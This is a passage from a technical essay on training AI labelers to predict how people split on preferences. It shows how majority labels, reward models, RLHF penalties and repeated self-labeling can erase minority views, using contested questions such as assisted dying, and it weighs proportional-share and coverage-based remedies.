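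Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash cast all 50,000 training votes while playing randomly chosen personas, because they found that most existing datasets have too few raters per item to give reliable vote shares. Their study shows that a labeler can learn a distribution of votes, but gives no evidence that the distribution is a human one. They also tested the Brier-trained Gemma on PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with three human judges each. It agreed with the majority in 73% of cases, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This test measures only agreement with the majority and leaves out the untrained Gemma, so it gives little evidence about how well the model predicts human vote shares or what the training added.

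### Correcting the output of an untrained labeler

Temperature scaling, the third row of the table, fits only one number, yet it achieved about four-fifths of the best method's improvement on Gemma and two-thirds on Qwen. The developer divides the labeler's log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, by a constant $T$ and converts the result back into a probability. With $T = 3.5$, a report of 95/5 becomes 70/30 and 99/1 becomes 79/21. Labelers are usually overconfident, so applying the same correction to every report helps almost everywhere.

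Temperature scaling can work because token probabilities carry some information about human disagreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that they were closer to human vote shares than single winning labels were in all six of its comparisons of datasets and models. But temperature scaling can't change which response has the highest probability, and it adjusts equally confident verdicts by the same amount. If a labeler gives 95/5 both to an item people agree on unanimously and to one where they split 70/30, a temperature that corrects the second item also moves the first to 70/30.

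The developer also has to fit $T$ to the right target. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to human shares, on an image dataset and on ChaosNLI. Fitting to majority labels gave a worse Brier score in all nine configurations, by between 0.002 and 0.134. The derivation above would suggest this result, because fitting to majority labels treats the population as if everyone had chosen the majority label.

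Other corrections can also move probability from one rating to another. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) learns a mapping from a model's labels to human ones. This helps when the model gives ratings at the top of the scale far more often than people do, as in the paper's translation example. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical model of the difference between human and AI scores from a small set of human labels. Both approaches need only the labeler's output, so they suit commercial models whose parameters the developer can't change.

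Such corrections vary in how much they help. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 2,000 Reddit comments that people had sorted into 28 emotional categories. The best correction reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human label distributions by about 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 14% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-8B, two of the three increased the divergence. No corrected model had a divergence below 0.449, while a much smaller model trained on the same kind of human labels reached 0.299.

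### Training on human ratings

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained labelers on human ratings directly. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the work as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Their loss combines two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, KL(p \,\|\, q) + (1-\alpha)\, CE(r, q)$$

Here $p$ is the set of human shares, $q$ is the labeler's probabilities, and $r$ is a label that puts all the probability on the majority's choice. The first term is the logarithmic score averaged over an item's votes, minus a constant, so it is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. The second term is a cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on a single correct answer. Chen and colleagues added it to keep training stable.

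That stability comes with a bias toward the majority. The sum of the two terms is lowest at $q = \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$, which overstates the majority's share unless $\alpha$ is 1. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the best report for a population that splits 70/30 is 76/24. A developer who uses this loss for contested questions should know that it understates the minority's share by design.

Chen and colleagues also accounted for the small number of raters per item. Before each update, their procedure searches near the observed shares for the distribution that the labeler currently predicts worst, and trains on it. This makes the labeler less likely to fit chance variation in a panel of five. They report that their labeler matched human distributions more closely than GPT-4o or a labeler trained on majority labels did.

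*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) describes a way to adjust a labeler's predictions without changing its own parameters. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. The method adds a correction to the hidden state at one layer. The correction is usually a mixture of eight learned directions, and a small trained function computes the mixture for each item from the hidden state and the labeler's original ratings. The remaining layers then turn the corrected state into a probability for each possible rating. For ratings on a scale, training uses the ranked probability score, which is related to the Brier score but penalizes a prediction of 4 less than a prediction of 1 when the rater gave a 5.

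They first tested whether such corrections could work at all by calculating them from each test item's own human ratings. This reduced the average Jensen–Shannon distance over 14 benchmarks from 0.565 to 0.179 for a labeler built on Qwen2.5-7B. In practice, a labeler has no such ratings, so the corrections have to be predicted. The table compares the resulting method with others on the same benchmarks.

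| Method | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Untrained labeler | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 |
| NAPHA, from log-probabilities | 0.396 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning with the loss of Chen and colleagues | 0.338 |

NAPHA comes from *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution* by Steindl and colleagues (2026). It sorts items into three groups by how uncertain the labeler is and gives each group its own small network, which maps the labeler's probabilities to human shares. Lyu and colleagues had to rebuild NAPHA without the original code, and they used token probabilities as input instead of shares that the model writes out, so their result may understate how well the method performs. Dirichlet calibration is an older method that computes each corrected rating from a weighted combination of all the original ones.

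Fine-tuning gave the closest match, but it changed 10.1 million parameters, while steering trained at most about 115,000. The gap between Dirichlet calibration and steering was modest, at 0.025, and calibration doesn't require access to the model's internals. A developer who can see only a commercial model's rating probabilities could therefore get most of the benefit.

The average also overstates the gains from all of the trained methods. Nearly 40% of steering's total improvement comes from two of the 14 benchmarks, which rate the consistency and fluency of news summaries. About 85% of the human ratings on them are fives, so a labeler can greatly improve its match by learning to predict mostly fives. On the other hand, most of the benchmarks have only three raters per item, which makes labelers look less accurate than they are. Even a labeler that correctly reported a 70/30 split would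 be about 0.19 away from the raters' votes by chance alone. ChaosNLI is more reliable because it has 100 raters for each test item. On that benchmark, Dirichlet calibration reduced the distance from 0.371 to 0.214, and steering reduced it to 0.198.

More accurate predictions of the share of people who would give each answer are useful even when they are imperfect. On the two datasets tested, with human ratings for a tenth of the items, adding the steered labeler's predictions improved the precision of the estimated population average as much as collecting 38% to 39% more human ratings would have. But Lyu and colleagues trained a separate correction for each benchmark, and in their preliminary tests the corrections transferred poorly between benchmarks. A labeler trained to predict how people disagree about summaries may therefore be poor at predicting how they disagree about assisted dying.

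### Spectrum Tuning

A more general approach is to train a model to predict many kinds of distribution, in the hope that it will also predict new ones well. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, chat preferences and draws from random number generators. Each training example describes a task and then lists a series of outputs in random order. The model has to predict every output, and the loss is computed only on those predictions.

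The model can base its first prediction only on the description, so it does best by giving each possible answer a probability that matches how often that answer occurs. Later predictions can also use the earlier outputs. The loss is again the logarithmic score, applied to one sample at a time. Training goes through the data only once, which limits memorization.

They tested three model families on seven datasets from sources absent from the training data. Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions better than the original pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10, and worse in one. Its advantage over instruction-tuned models, which have had the usual training as assistants, was much larger. Two of the datasets contain human opinions on public questions, GlobalOQA from international surveys and Habermas from people's positions in political discussions. The table gives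 the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOQA | Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Habermas | Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Habermas | Qwen3 14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
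| Habermas | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

So most of the advantage on political opinions comes from avoiding the damage from instruction tuning. The results also extend the 2024 finding that post-training moves models away from survey distributions to two 2025 model families, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. But pretrained models given only a description of the task put about half of their probability on text that was not a valid answer, which the divergence figures leave out. The spectrum-tuned models put over 90% on valid answers.

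Developers may not need the pretrained model, which companies often keep private. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned versions instead, the average divergence was the same, 0.069. But the default version, which starts from the pretrained model, generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability, and a labeler needs ability as well as accurate proportions. There is little evidence on preference labeling. One held-out task asked models to predict an individual's choices between chatbot responses from a few earlier choices. Spectrum Tuning gave better probabilities than either of the other versions, but it did not consistently predict the chosen response more often.

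### What the votes have to supply

A proper scoring rule rewards a labeler for matching the preferences of the annotators who voted, even if they don't represent the population. Li and colleagues define the target as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response, which leaves open who the annotators should be. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups. In the first, 90% prefer A to C, and the second splits evenly, so 70% of the population prefers A. If four-fifths of the annotators come from the first group, the labeler gets its best expected Brier score by predicting 82%. More votes from the same pool will only make it more confident in that incorrect figure.

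The developer can correct this by weighting each vote from the first group by 0.625 and each vote from the second by 2.5, which restores the 70%. This requires a record of each voter's group. Someone also has to decide which population the weights should reproduce, since no training method can settle that. A company with users in many countries could reasonably choose its users, the citizens of one country, or adults worldwide, and each choice could produce a different label.

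The need to choose a population is easy to miss in a familiar benchmark such as the news-summary data, which contain ratings from both experts and crowd workers. Chen and colleagues describe both groups as raters, while Lyu and colleagues kept only the experts because the crowd's average ratings were almost uncorrelated with theirs. In about half of the records, all five crowd ratings were identical copies, so faulty data may partly explain the low correlation. Still, a labeler trained on one group's ratings would have learned very little about the other's.

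Capturing the views of small groups takes many more votes than most datasets contain. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of three people has a 73% chance of including nobody from it. Pooling across items helps, since 50,000 items with one vote each would yield about 5,000 votes from that group. But if one item in a hundred concerned a moral controversy, only about 50 of those 5,000 votes would be on moral controversies, and they would be spread over many different ones.

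The existing human data also say little about contested values. The 14 benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues used cover the following subjects.

| What people judged | Benchmarks | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of news summaries | 4 | 3 |
| Quality of conversational replies | 4 | 3 |
| Quality of answers to instructions | 2 | 3 to 3.4 on average |
| Preference between pieces of code | 1 | 3 |
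| Whether one sentence follows from another | 1 | 5 in training, 100 in testing |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 1 | 5 |
| Who was in the wrong in a real-life anecdote | 1 | 8 (median) |

Only the last, Scruples, is about ethics, and it deals with personal conflicts that members of an online community voted on. Steering reduced the distance there from 0.683 to 0.348, which is limited but encouraging evidence that moral judgments are not unusually hard to predict. None of the four datasets that Chen and colleagues used focuses on politics or morality, and Li and colleagues drew their prompts from general collections of instructions.

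GlobalOQA and Habermas cover political questions, but they record people's opinions on an issue, not which responses they prefer. A labeler trained on them could wrongly predict that a supporter of assisted dying would prefer a response arguing for it, when that person would rather read both sides.

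## What frequency matching does to minority positions

Suppose a developer has solved these problems and its labeler reports every share correctly. The labeler returns 70/30 for response A, which argues for legal assisted dying, over response B, which argues against it. The opponents' 30% can still disappear at five points: when a model writes the responses that people compare, when a developer merges votes into labels, when a reward model turns the labels into scores, when training fits a policy to those scores, and when the finished model labels data for its successor. Simple arithmetic gives the loss at each step in an idealized pipeline where every model fits its data perfectly. Real training is messier, but a more accurate labeler can't prevent a loss that occurs even when every model fits perfectly.

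### Views that no response expresses

People can only choose among the responses they are shown. If every candidate argues for legalization, opponents will pick the one they mind least, and their votes will mostly reflect which wording they prefer. If the candidates are A and C, opponents will pick C, and the data will look as if 30% of people wanted an even-handed answer. A labeler that predicts these votes perfectly will also miss what opponents would have preferred.

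Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how narrow the usual candidate responses are. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was a default response from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers selected the other three to span a dimension of human values. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy).

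People in all five countries varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts, and in English nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter. Only 41% of people had scores at least as secular and as self-expressive as the lowest model scores. When models wrote sets of four responses to a prompt, 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. If the four responses are independent and all prompts are alike, about one response in 25 is traditional. Making the output more random did not reliably help. The lean toward secular, self-expressive responses was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi.

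GPT-4o classified the models' responses, so these figures also depend on an AI labeler. It agreed with the researchers' classification of the hand-picked responses 80% to 91% of the time. Errors of that size could shift the coverage figures by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the wide gap between the models and the people.

The study's remedy is to ask one model for four responses at once and tell it that they should represent diverse values. The authors call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. It raised coverage of traditional values to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

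They also tested whether the extra variety helps training. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and had a GPT-4o judge pick whichever candidate response was closer to one chosen value, such as tradition. With ordinary candidates, even PRISM's original ones from 21 different models, fine-tuned Llama models beat their untrained versions only about half the time. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. So the obstacle was the lack of responses expressing the chosen value. But every label in a given run favored the same value, and the same judge labeled the data and graded the results. The experiment shows that a model can learn a neglected value once the candidates express it, but not that a value held by 30% of people would appear in 30% of the model's responses.

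Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used this sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can roughly estimate how people split on each one. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four candidate responses came from the new method and the fourth was an ordinary Llama response.

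### Merging votes into labels

Once both A and B are among the candidates, the labels can record the 30%. If one randomly chosen person votes on each of many similar items, 30% of the labels will favor the response like B, so the split is visible across the collection even though each label records only one choice.

Suppose instead that five people vote on each item and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. B now wins an item only when at least three of its five voters are opponents:

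$$P(\text{B wins}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k} \approx 0.16$$

The labels now split 84/16. With eleven voters per item they would split 92/8, so a developer who pays for more votes to clean up the labels shrinks the minority's share further. Smaller groups lose proportionally more. With five voters, a view that 10% of people hold wins under 1% of the items. A labeler that always outputs its most likely verdict produces a 100/0 split, even if it assigns A a probability of exactly 0.70.

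This kind of cleaning makes sense when the disagreement comes from mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers wrongly apply it to preferences too. They observe that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several judgments into a single label. On the arithmetic above, using one annotator per item preserves overall shares better than merging does, but it can't show which items people disagree on. Xu and colleagues ask dataset builders to publish every annotator's judgment, as the builders of HelpSteer2 did after first releasing only average scores.

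### What the scores keep

With two responses and unmerged votes, the reward model loses no information about the minority, because the gap between the two scores, $\ln(7/3)$ or about 0.85, reflects the minority's share of the votes. Majority-of-five labels produce a gap of about 1.64. Unanimous labels have no best gap, because a wider one always fits slightly better, so training keeps widening the gap until the developer stops it or a penalty limits it.

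The analysis is more complicated when there are more than two responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the reward model's input omits something that affects people's choices, which they call hidden context. It can be a rater's mood or the instructions the rater followed, but it is usually the rater's identity. For example, a reward model receives votes from supporters and opponents of assisted dying with no record of which side cast each vote, and it still has to give each response one score.

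They proved that the resulting scores rank responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below it. In their version,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. This is the average win rate, with a response counted as winning half the time against itself. The theorem assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. Leaving out the comparison of a response with itself, A averages 0.7, C averages 0.5 because it beats B and loses to A, and B averages 0.3. Including it gives 0.63, 0.50 and 0.37, in the same order.

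An average over rivals depends on which rivals are included, so the choice of candidates matters again here. Suppose the set also contains two clumsy arguments for legalization. Supporters rank both below C but above B. Opponents find them less persuasive than A, so they rank both above A but below C. A still beats every rival by 70 to 30, for an average of 0.7. But everyone prefers C to the two new arguments, so C's average is now (0.3 + 0.7 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.75. The reward model would rank the even-handed response first, although nobody's opinion has changed and 70% of people prefer A to C.

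Borda scores also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In a 60/40 population with the original three responses, A averages 0.6 and C averages 0.5. If the opponents falsely rank C above B, their real favorite, C beats B unanimously and its average rises to 0.7. The false ranking prevents a policy that argues for legalization, and a labeler trained on these votes would reproduce it.

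Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the damage with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The reward model scores that information poorly, so the assistant stops offering it to the students who need it. Much of the harm arises because pairwise votes don't record how strongly those students care.

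The proposed remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response, much like the mean-and-variance models tested on diverging preferences. The training data mixed labels from people judging helpfulness with labels from people judging harmlessness, and didn't identify which were which. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture gave the harmful response the higher score on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. A minority's strong objection can therefore affect the predicted distribution in a way that a developer can use, even when the data don't identify the minority.

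### From scores to a policy

The last step of training turns scores into behavior, and only the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy from giving A every time. With $\pi_i$ for the policy's probability of response $i$, $\pi^0_i$ for the starting model's, and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, training maximizes

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \beta \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi^0_i}$$

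The second sum is the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting model. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, so $r_i - \beta\log(\pi_i/\pi^0_i)$ has to be the same for every response. Subtracting the expression for B from the one for A gives

$$\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = \frac{\pi^0_A}{\pi^0_B}\, e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta} = \frac{\pi^0_A}{\pi^0_B}\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

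Training therefore raises the population's odds to the power $1/\beta$ and multiplies the result by the starting model's odds. The table shows how often the trained model argues against legalization, for two ways of making labels and two starting models. These figures hold if all responses on the same side get the same score.

| Labels | Starting odds, A to B | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
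| Individual votes | 50/50 | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |
| Majority of five | 50/50 | 16% | 3.7% | below 0.00001% |
| Individual votes | 90/10 | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.002% |
| Majority of five | 90/10 | 2.1% | 0.4% | below 0.00001% |

Only the first cell preserves the 30%, and that result requires unmerged votes, a starting model with no lean, and a penalty weight of exactly 1. A developer can lower the power by raising $\beta$, but a very heavy penalty only returns the policy to the starting model. If that model already argues for legalization 90% of the time, no positive $\beta$ will bring the share down to 70%, because a higher score for A can only increase A's share.

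In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) focused their criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the starting model. If that model gives one response nearly all the probability, the trained policy will too, even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They call this preference collapse. They also showed that other penalties of the same general type don't remove the bias, and argued that stopping training early only reduces it.

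To check whether such lopsided starting odds occur, they had OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B generate pairs of responses and compared the two probabilities. For most pairs, the starting model gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text grows.

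If they are right, the finding is weaker evidence about minority views than it first appears. A short argument against assisted dying can be a million times more probable than one particular long argument for it, because the model could have written so many other long arguments. How well the model represents opponents of assisted dying depends on the total probability of all the texts that take their side. Zhang, Milli and colleagues provide better evidence that starting models neglect some views, because they counted values in the candidate responses they sampled instead of counting individual texts.

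### Matching the preferences in the reward model

Xiao and colleagues propose to remove the starting model from the objective. Their method, preference matching, rewards the policy for spreading its probability, using the entropy of its responses:

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$$

By the same reasoning, the best policy has $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{r_i}$. The odds of A to B are then 7 to 3, whatever the starting model preferred. The authors proved that no essentially different penalty achieves this.

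The starting model had kept the output readable, though. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model may not score nonsense reliably. OPT-1.3B trained with the new objective had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. Perplexity is lower for text that is more predictable to the model. The paper therefore restricts the entropy term to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. This means the starting model again determines what counts as a normal response, which could exclude a rare view along with the nonsense.

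The restricted version moved policies closer to the reward model's preferences. On Llama-2-7B, the average KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 with $\beta$ at 1, and from 1.53 to 1.33 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The best result on OPT-1.3B was 0.68, compared with 1.16 under standard training. A divergence of 1.57 is still large. Assuming natural logarithms, a policy would have that divergence if it always chose a response the reward model gave a 21% chance. In the same Llama run, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method meant to spread probability. Both models are small and old, and the test compares policies with a reward model, not with people.

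That last difference matters even in theory. With A, B and C as candidates, the best-fitting scores from the 70/30 population give a preference-matching policy that produces A 53% of the time, C 30% and B 17%, even though 30% of people rank B first and nobody ranks C first. The policy matches the reward model exactly, but the reward model's scores already represent part of the opposition as support for even-handedness.

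A better reward model can't fully fix this, because pairwise labels don't contain the necessary information. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, C, B and the other half ranks them B, C, A. Every comparison splits 50/50, and C is nobody's favorite. If the two halves instead rank them C, A, B and B, A, C, every comparison still splits 50/50, but C is the favorite of half the population. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of ambiguity to show that no method based on pairwise shares can always weight each response by the share of people who like it best.

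The pairwise shares do limit how many people can have each response as their favorite. If 30% of people prefer B to A, at most 30% can have B as their favorite. Kim and colleagues work out which populations are consistent with the observed shares, then build a policy that chooses each group's favorite with a probability of at least some fraction of the group's share of the population. A developer can also ask an AI labeler what share of people would rank each response first, which is expensive to find out from human raters. The estimate is only as good as the labeler's information about the population.

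Replacing the reward model with a contest between policies doesn't help the minority here. In Nash learning, training looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time against those of any rival policy. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) examines the conditions under which this would preserve minority preferences. The running example doesn't meet one of them, because A beats both other responses by 70 to 30. A is therefore the only solution, and the policy never argues against legalization. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that Nash learning mixes responses when no single response beats all the others, provided that there are no exact ties. They also proved that no smooth, learnable transformation of the preference shares can in general make such a contest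 reproduce a chosen distribution, even when the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences correctly.

### When each model labels for the next

If developers use a trained model as the next labeler, small distortions compound. Suppose each round squares the odds, as training with $\beta$ at 0.5 does when the starting model favors neither side. A's share goes from 70% to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%. Taking the majority of five sampled verdicts from each round's labeler gives almost the same series.

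Setting $\beta$ to 1 prevents this only if every round begins from a neutral model. If each trained model is both the labeler and the starting point for its successor, the formula still squares its odds each round. Fresh human votes slow the process down. If new votes split 70/30 each round and each policy starts from the last, A's share goes from 70% to 84%, 93% and 97%. If every round instead starts from a neutral model, with $\beta$ at 0.5 and labels drawn half from people and half from the previous model, the opponents' share settles at about 4%, down from 30%.

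A method that matched shares exactly would avoid the drift toward the majority, but it could still lose views by chance. Suppose each round learns A's share, $p$, from $n$ verdicts sampled from the previous model. The expected share stays at 70%, but the actual share wanders, and the expected disagreement shrinks a little each time:

$$E[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)p_t(1-p_t)$$

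If the chain runs long enough without new human data, only one view remains. That view will be support for legalization in 70% of such chains and opposition in 30%, so the average across chains stays correct even though each chain loses a view.

For large $n$ this takes a very long time, and a developer with thousands of verdicts on assisted dying needn't worry about losing the opponents by chance in a few rounds. Rare views on narrow topics are more likely to disappear. A view that one person in fifty holds has a 36% chance of being absent from 50 sampled verdicts, and once its share is zero, later rounds can't sample it again. Storing the labeler's probability of 0.02 as a soft label avoids this particular loss, because the view stays in the data without having to be sampled.

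These calculations use fixed assumptions, but actual models carry over views from their original training text, developers change prompts and data between rounds, and a labeler's errors needn't favor the majority. The calculations still show which way a closed loop would tend, and a developer can track this by measuring the minority's share on the same set of questions after each round.

### The dispute over proportional shares

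Even if a developer got everything right, it isn't obvious that users would benefit. If 70% of people think assisted dying should be legal, someone who asks about it once has a 70% chance of getting that view and a 30% chance of getting the opposing one. Across a million conversations, opponents' views appear in 30% of the answers, but no single reader can see that. Even someone who asked three times, which most people don't do, would have only a 63% chance of reading both sides.

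Harmful majorities are a more serious problem. If 80% of a population thought a despised group deserved worse medical care, a policy that matched the population would produce arguments for worse care in eight out of ten conversations. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on questions that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. That restriction is reasonable, but someone has to decide which questions qualify, and a prejudiced population would probably include this one.

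Defenders of frequency matching can reply that majority labels do worse on both counts. Under those labels, the policy would argue against the despised group in every conversation, and no user would read the case against assisted dying. This seems right, but the reply works less well when a minority holds the harmful view. If 5% of people hold it, proportional matching repeats it in one conversation out of twenty, while majority labels would have removed it. The survival of many views is also not a sign of success by itself, since, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a concentrated distribution can be entirely appropriate when the population strongly agrees.

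Kim and colleagues also argue that proportional policies are more stable. When a population is almost evenly divided, a policy that only maximizes the score can switch from always giving A to always giving B because a handful of people changed their minds or a few annotators lied. A proportional policy would shift by a fraction of a point. Some uses also require knowing the shares themselves. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80.

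The objections apply mostly to what users read, while the strongest part of the defense concerns what developers record. Xu and colleagues, who hold that human disagreement is worth preserving for its own sake, compare the situation to a court that must issue one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions with it. A preference dataset can likewise keep the minority view, since a 70/30 label takes up hardly more space than a single winner. With that label, a developer can train a policy that always argues for legalization or one that argues each side in proportion. A label that records only the winner lacks the proportions needed to train the second policy.

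## Labeling for the full range of reasonable views

A label that matches the population records the 30% of people who oppose legal assisted dying, but a model trained on it still shows most users only one side. A labeler with the Overton target ignores the proportions and either lists every defensible verdict or rewards the response that covers the largest number of reasonable views. Listing verdicts mainly helps developers choose better labelers, while scoring by coverage does more to change what users read. Both methods require someone to decide which views are reasonable, and the best-known figure seems to overstate how well AI labelers judge coverage.

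### Asking raters for every defensible verdict

Most preference data come from forced choice, in which a rater must pick one verdict. In response-set rating, the rater selects every verdict they consider reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that the same forced choices can hide very different opinions. Suppose two hypothetical populations compare response A, which argues for legalization, with the even-handed response C. In both, anyone who considers both verdicts reasonable picks one at random when forced to choose.

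| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "A is better" | 70% | 40% |
| Accept only "C is better" | 30% | 0% |
| Accept both verdicts | 0% | 60% |
| Pick A when forced to choose | 70% | 70% |
| Accept "C is better" at all | 30% | 60% |

Forced choice produces a 70/30 split in both. But the first population is divided, while in the second everyone accepts the verdict for A and most people would accept either. If $\theta_A$ is the share who accept only A, $\theta_{AC}$ the share who accept both, and $f$ the chance that someone who accepts both picks A, then

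$$P(\text{pick A}) = \theta_A + f\,\theta_{AC}$$

For the second population, this is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70. Infinitely many combinations of the three quantities give the same total, so no amount of forced-choice data can recover the response sets.

A developer who chooses a labeler by how well it matches people's forced choices can pick the wrong one. Suppose 20% of people call a comment toxic when forced to choose, and half of the other 80% think "toxic" would also be a reasonable answer. Then 60% accept "toxic". A labeler that answers "toxic" 20% of the time and never accepts both answers would match the forced choices perfectly. But if the developer wants to remove comments that at least half of people could accept as toxic, relying on this labeler would wrongly leave the comment up, because it accepts "toxic" only 20% of the time.

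In the first draft of their study, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate toxicity on the Civil Comments dataset. The labeler chosen by the usual forced-choice checks performed 34% worse than the one chosen by checks that allowed several acceptable answers. A later version tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, such as the fluency and factual consistency of summaries. The models differed widely in how they handled ambiguous items. On fluency, the probability that a model would accept the positive answer after picking the negative one ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53.

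They then selected labelers by various measures of agreement and checked how well each selected labeler filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many texts were fluent, but one forced-choice measure favored GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose error was 28 percentage points larger. Selecting by simple agreement rates produced poor choices even when people seldom accepted more than one answer. Comparing the full forced-choice distributions worked nearly as well as using response sets, as long as fewer than 20% to 30% of the people who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one.

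The researchers simulated the response sets, though, using the range of behavior they had seen in the models, rather than collecting them from people. They also defined success in terms of response sets, which gives measures based on them a built-in advantage. The tasks were about text quality, toxicity and whether one statement follows from another, not moral controversies. The study shows convincingly how forced choice can mislead a developer, but not how often it would do so on questions like assisted dying.

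The remedy requires relatively little new data. Starting from existing forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues used only 100 paired ratings to estimate the conversion between the two formats, and the resulting measure selected labelers almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets. They also recommend adding a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option where possible. A tie is less informative on contested questions because it doesn't distinguish a rater who finds A and C equally good from one who prefers A but thinks others could reasonably prefer C.

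Response sets are less useful for training. If either verdict on A against B is defensible, labelers would naturally give the two responses equal scores. Equal scores provide no signal to change the responses' relative odds, so a starting model that argues for legalization nine times out of ten will keep doing so. The label no longer marks the opponents' view as worse, but it doesn't train the model to present that view.

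### Rewarding the response that covers more

Scoring by coverage does give the policy a reason to present both sides. Let $W$ be the window of reasonable views on a question and $Y$ the set of views that a response presents. Two quantities describe the match:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|Y \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|Y \cap W|}{|Y|}$$

Coverage is the share of the reasonable views that a response presents, and validity is the share of the response's views that are reasonable. If the window of reasonable views contains one view for legalization and one against, responses A and B each have a coverage of 0.5 and C has a coverage of 1. C therefore ranks highest regardless of how many people hold each view, as long as both views stay in the window.

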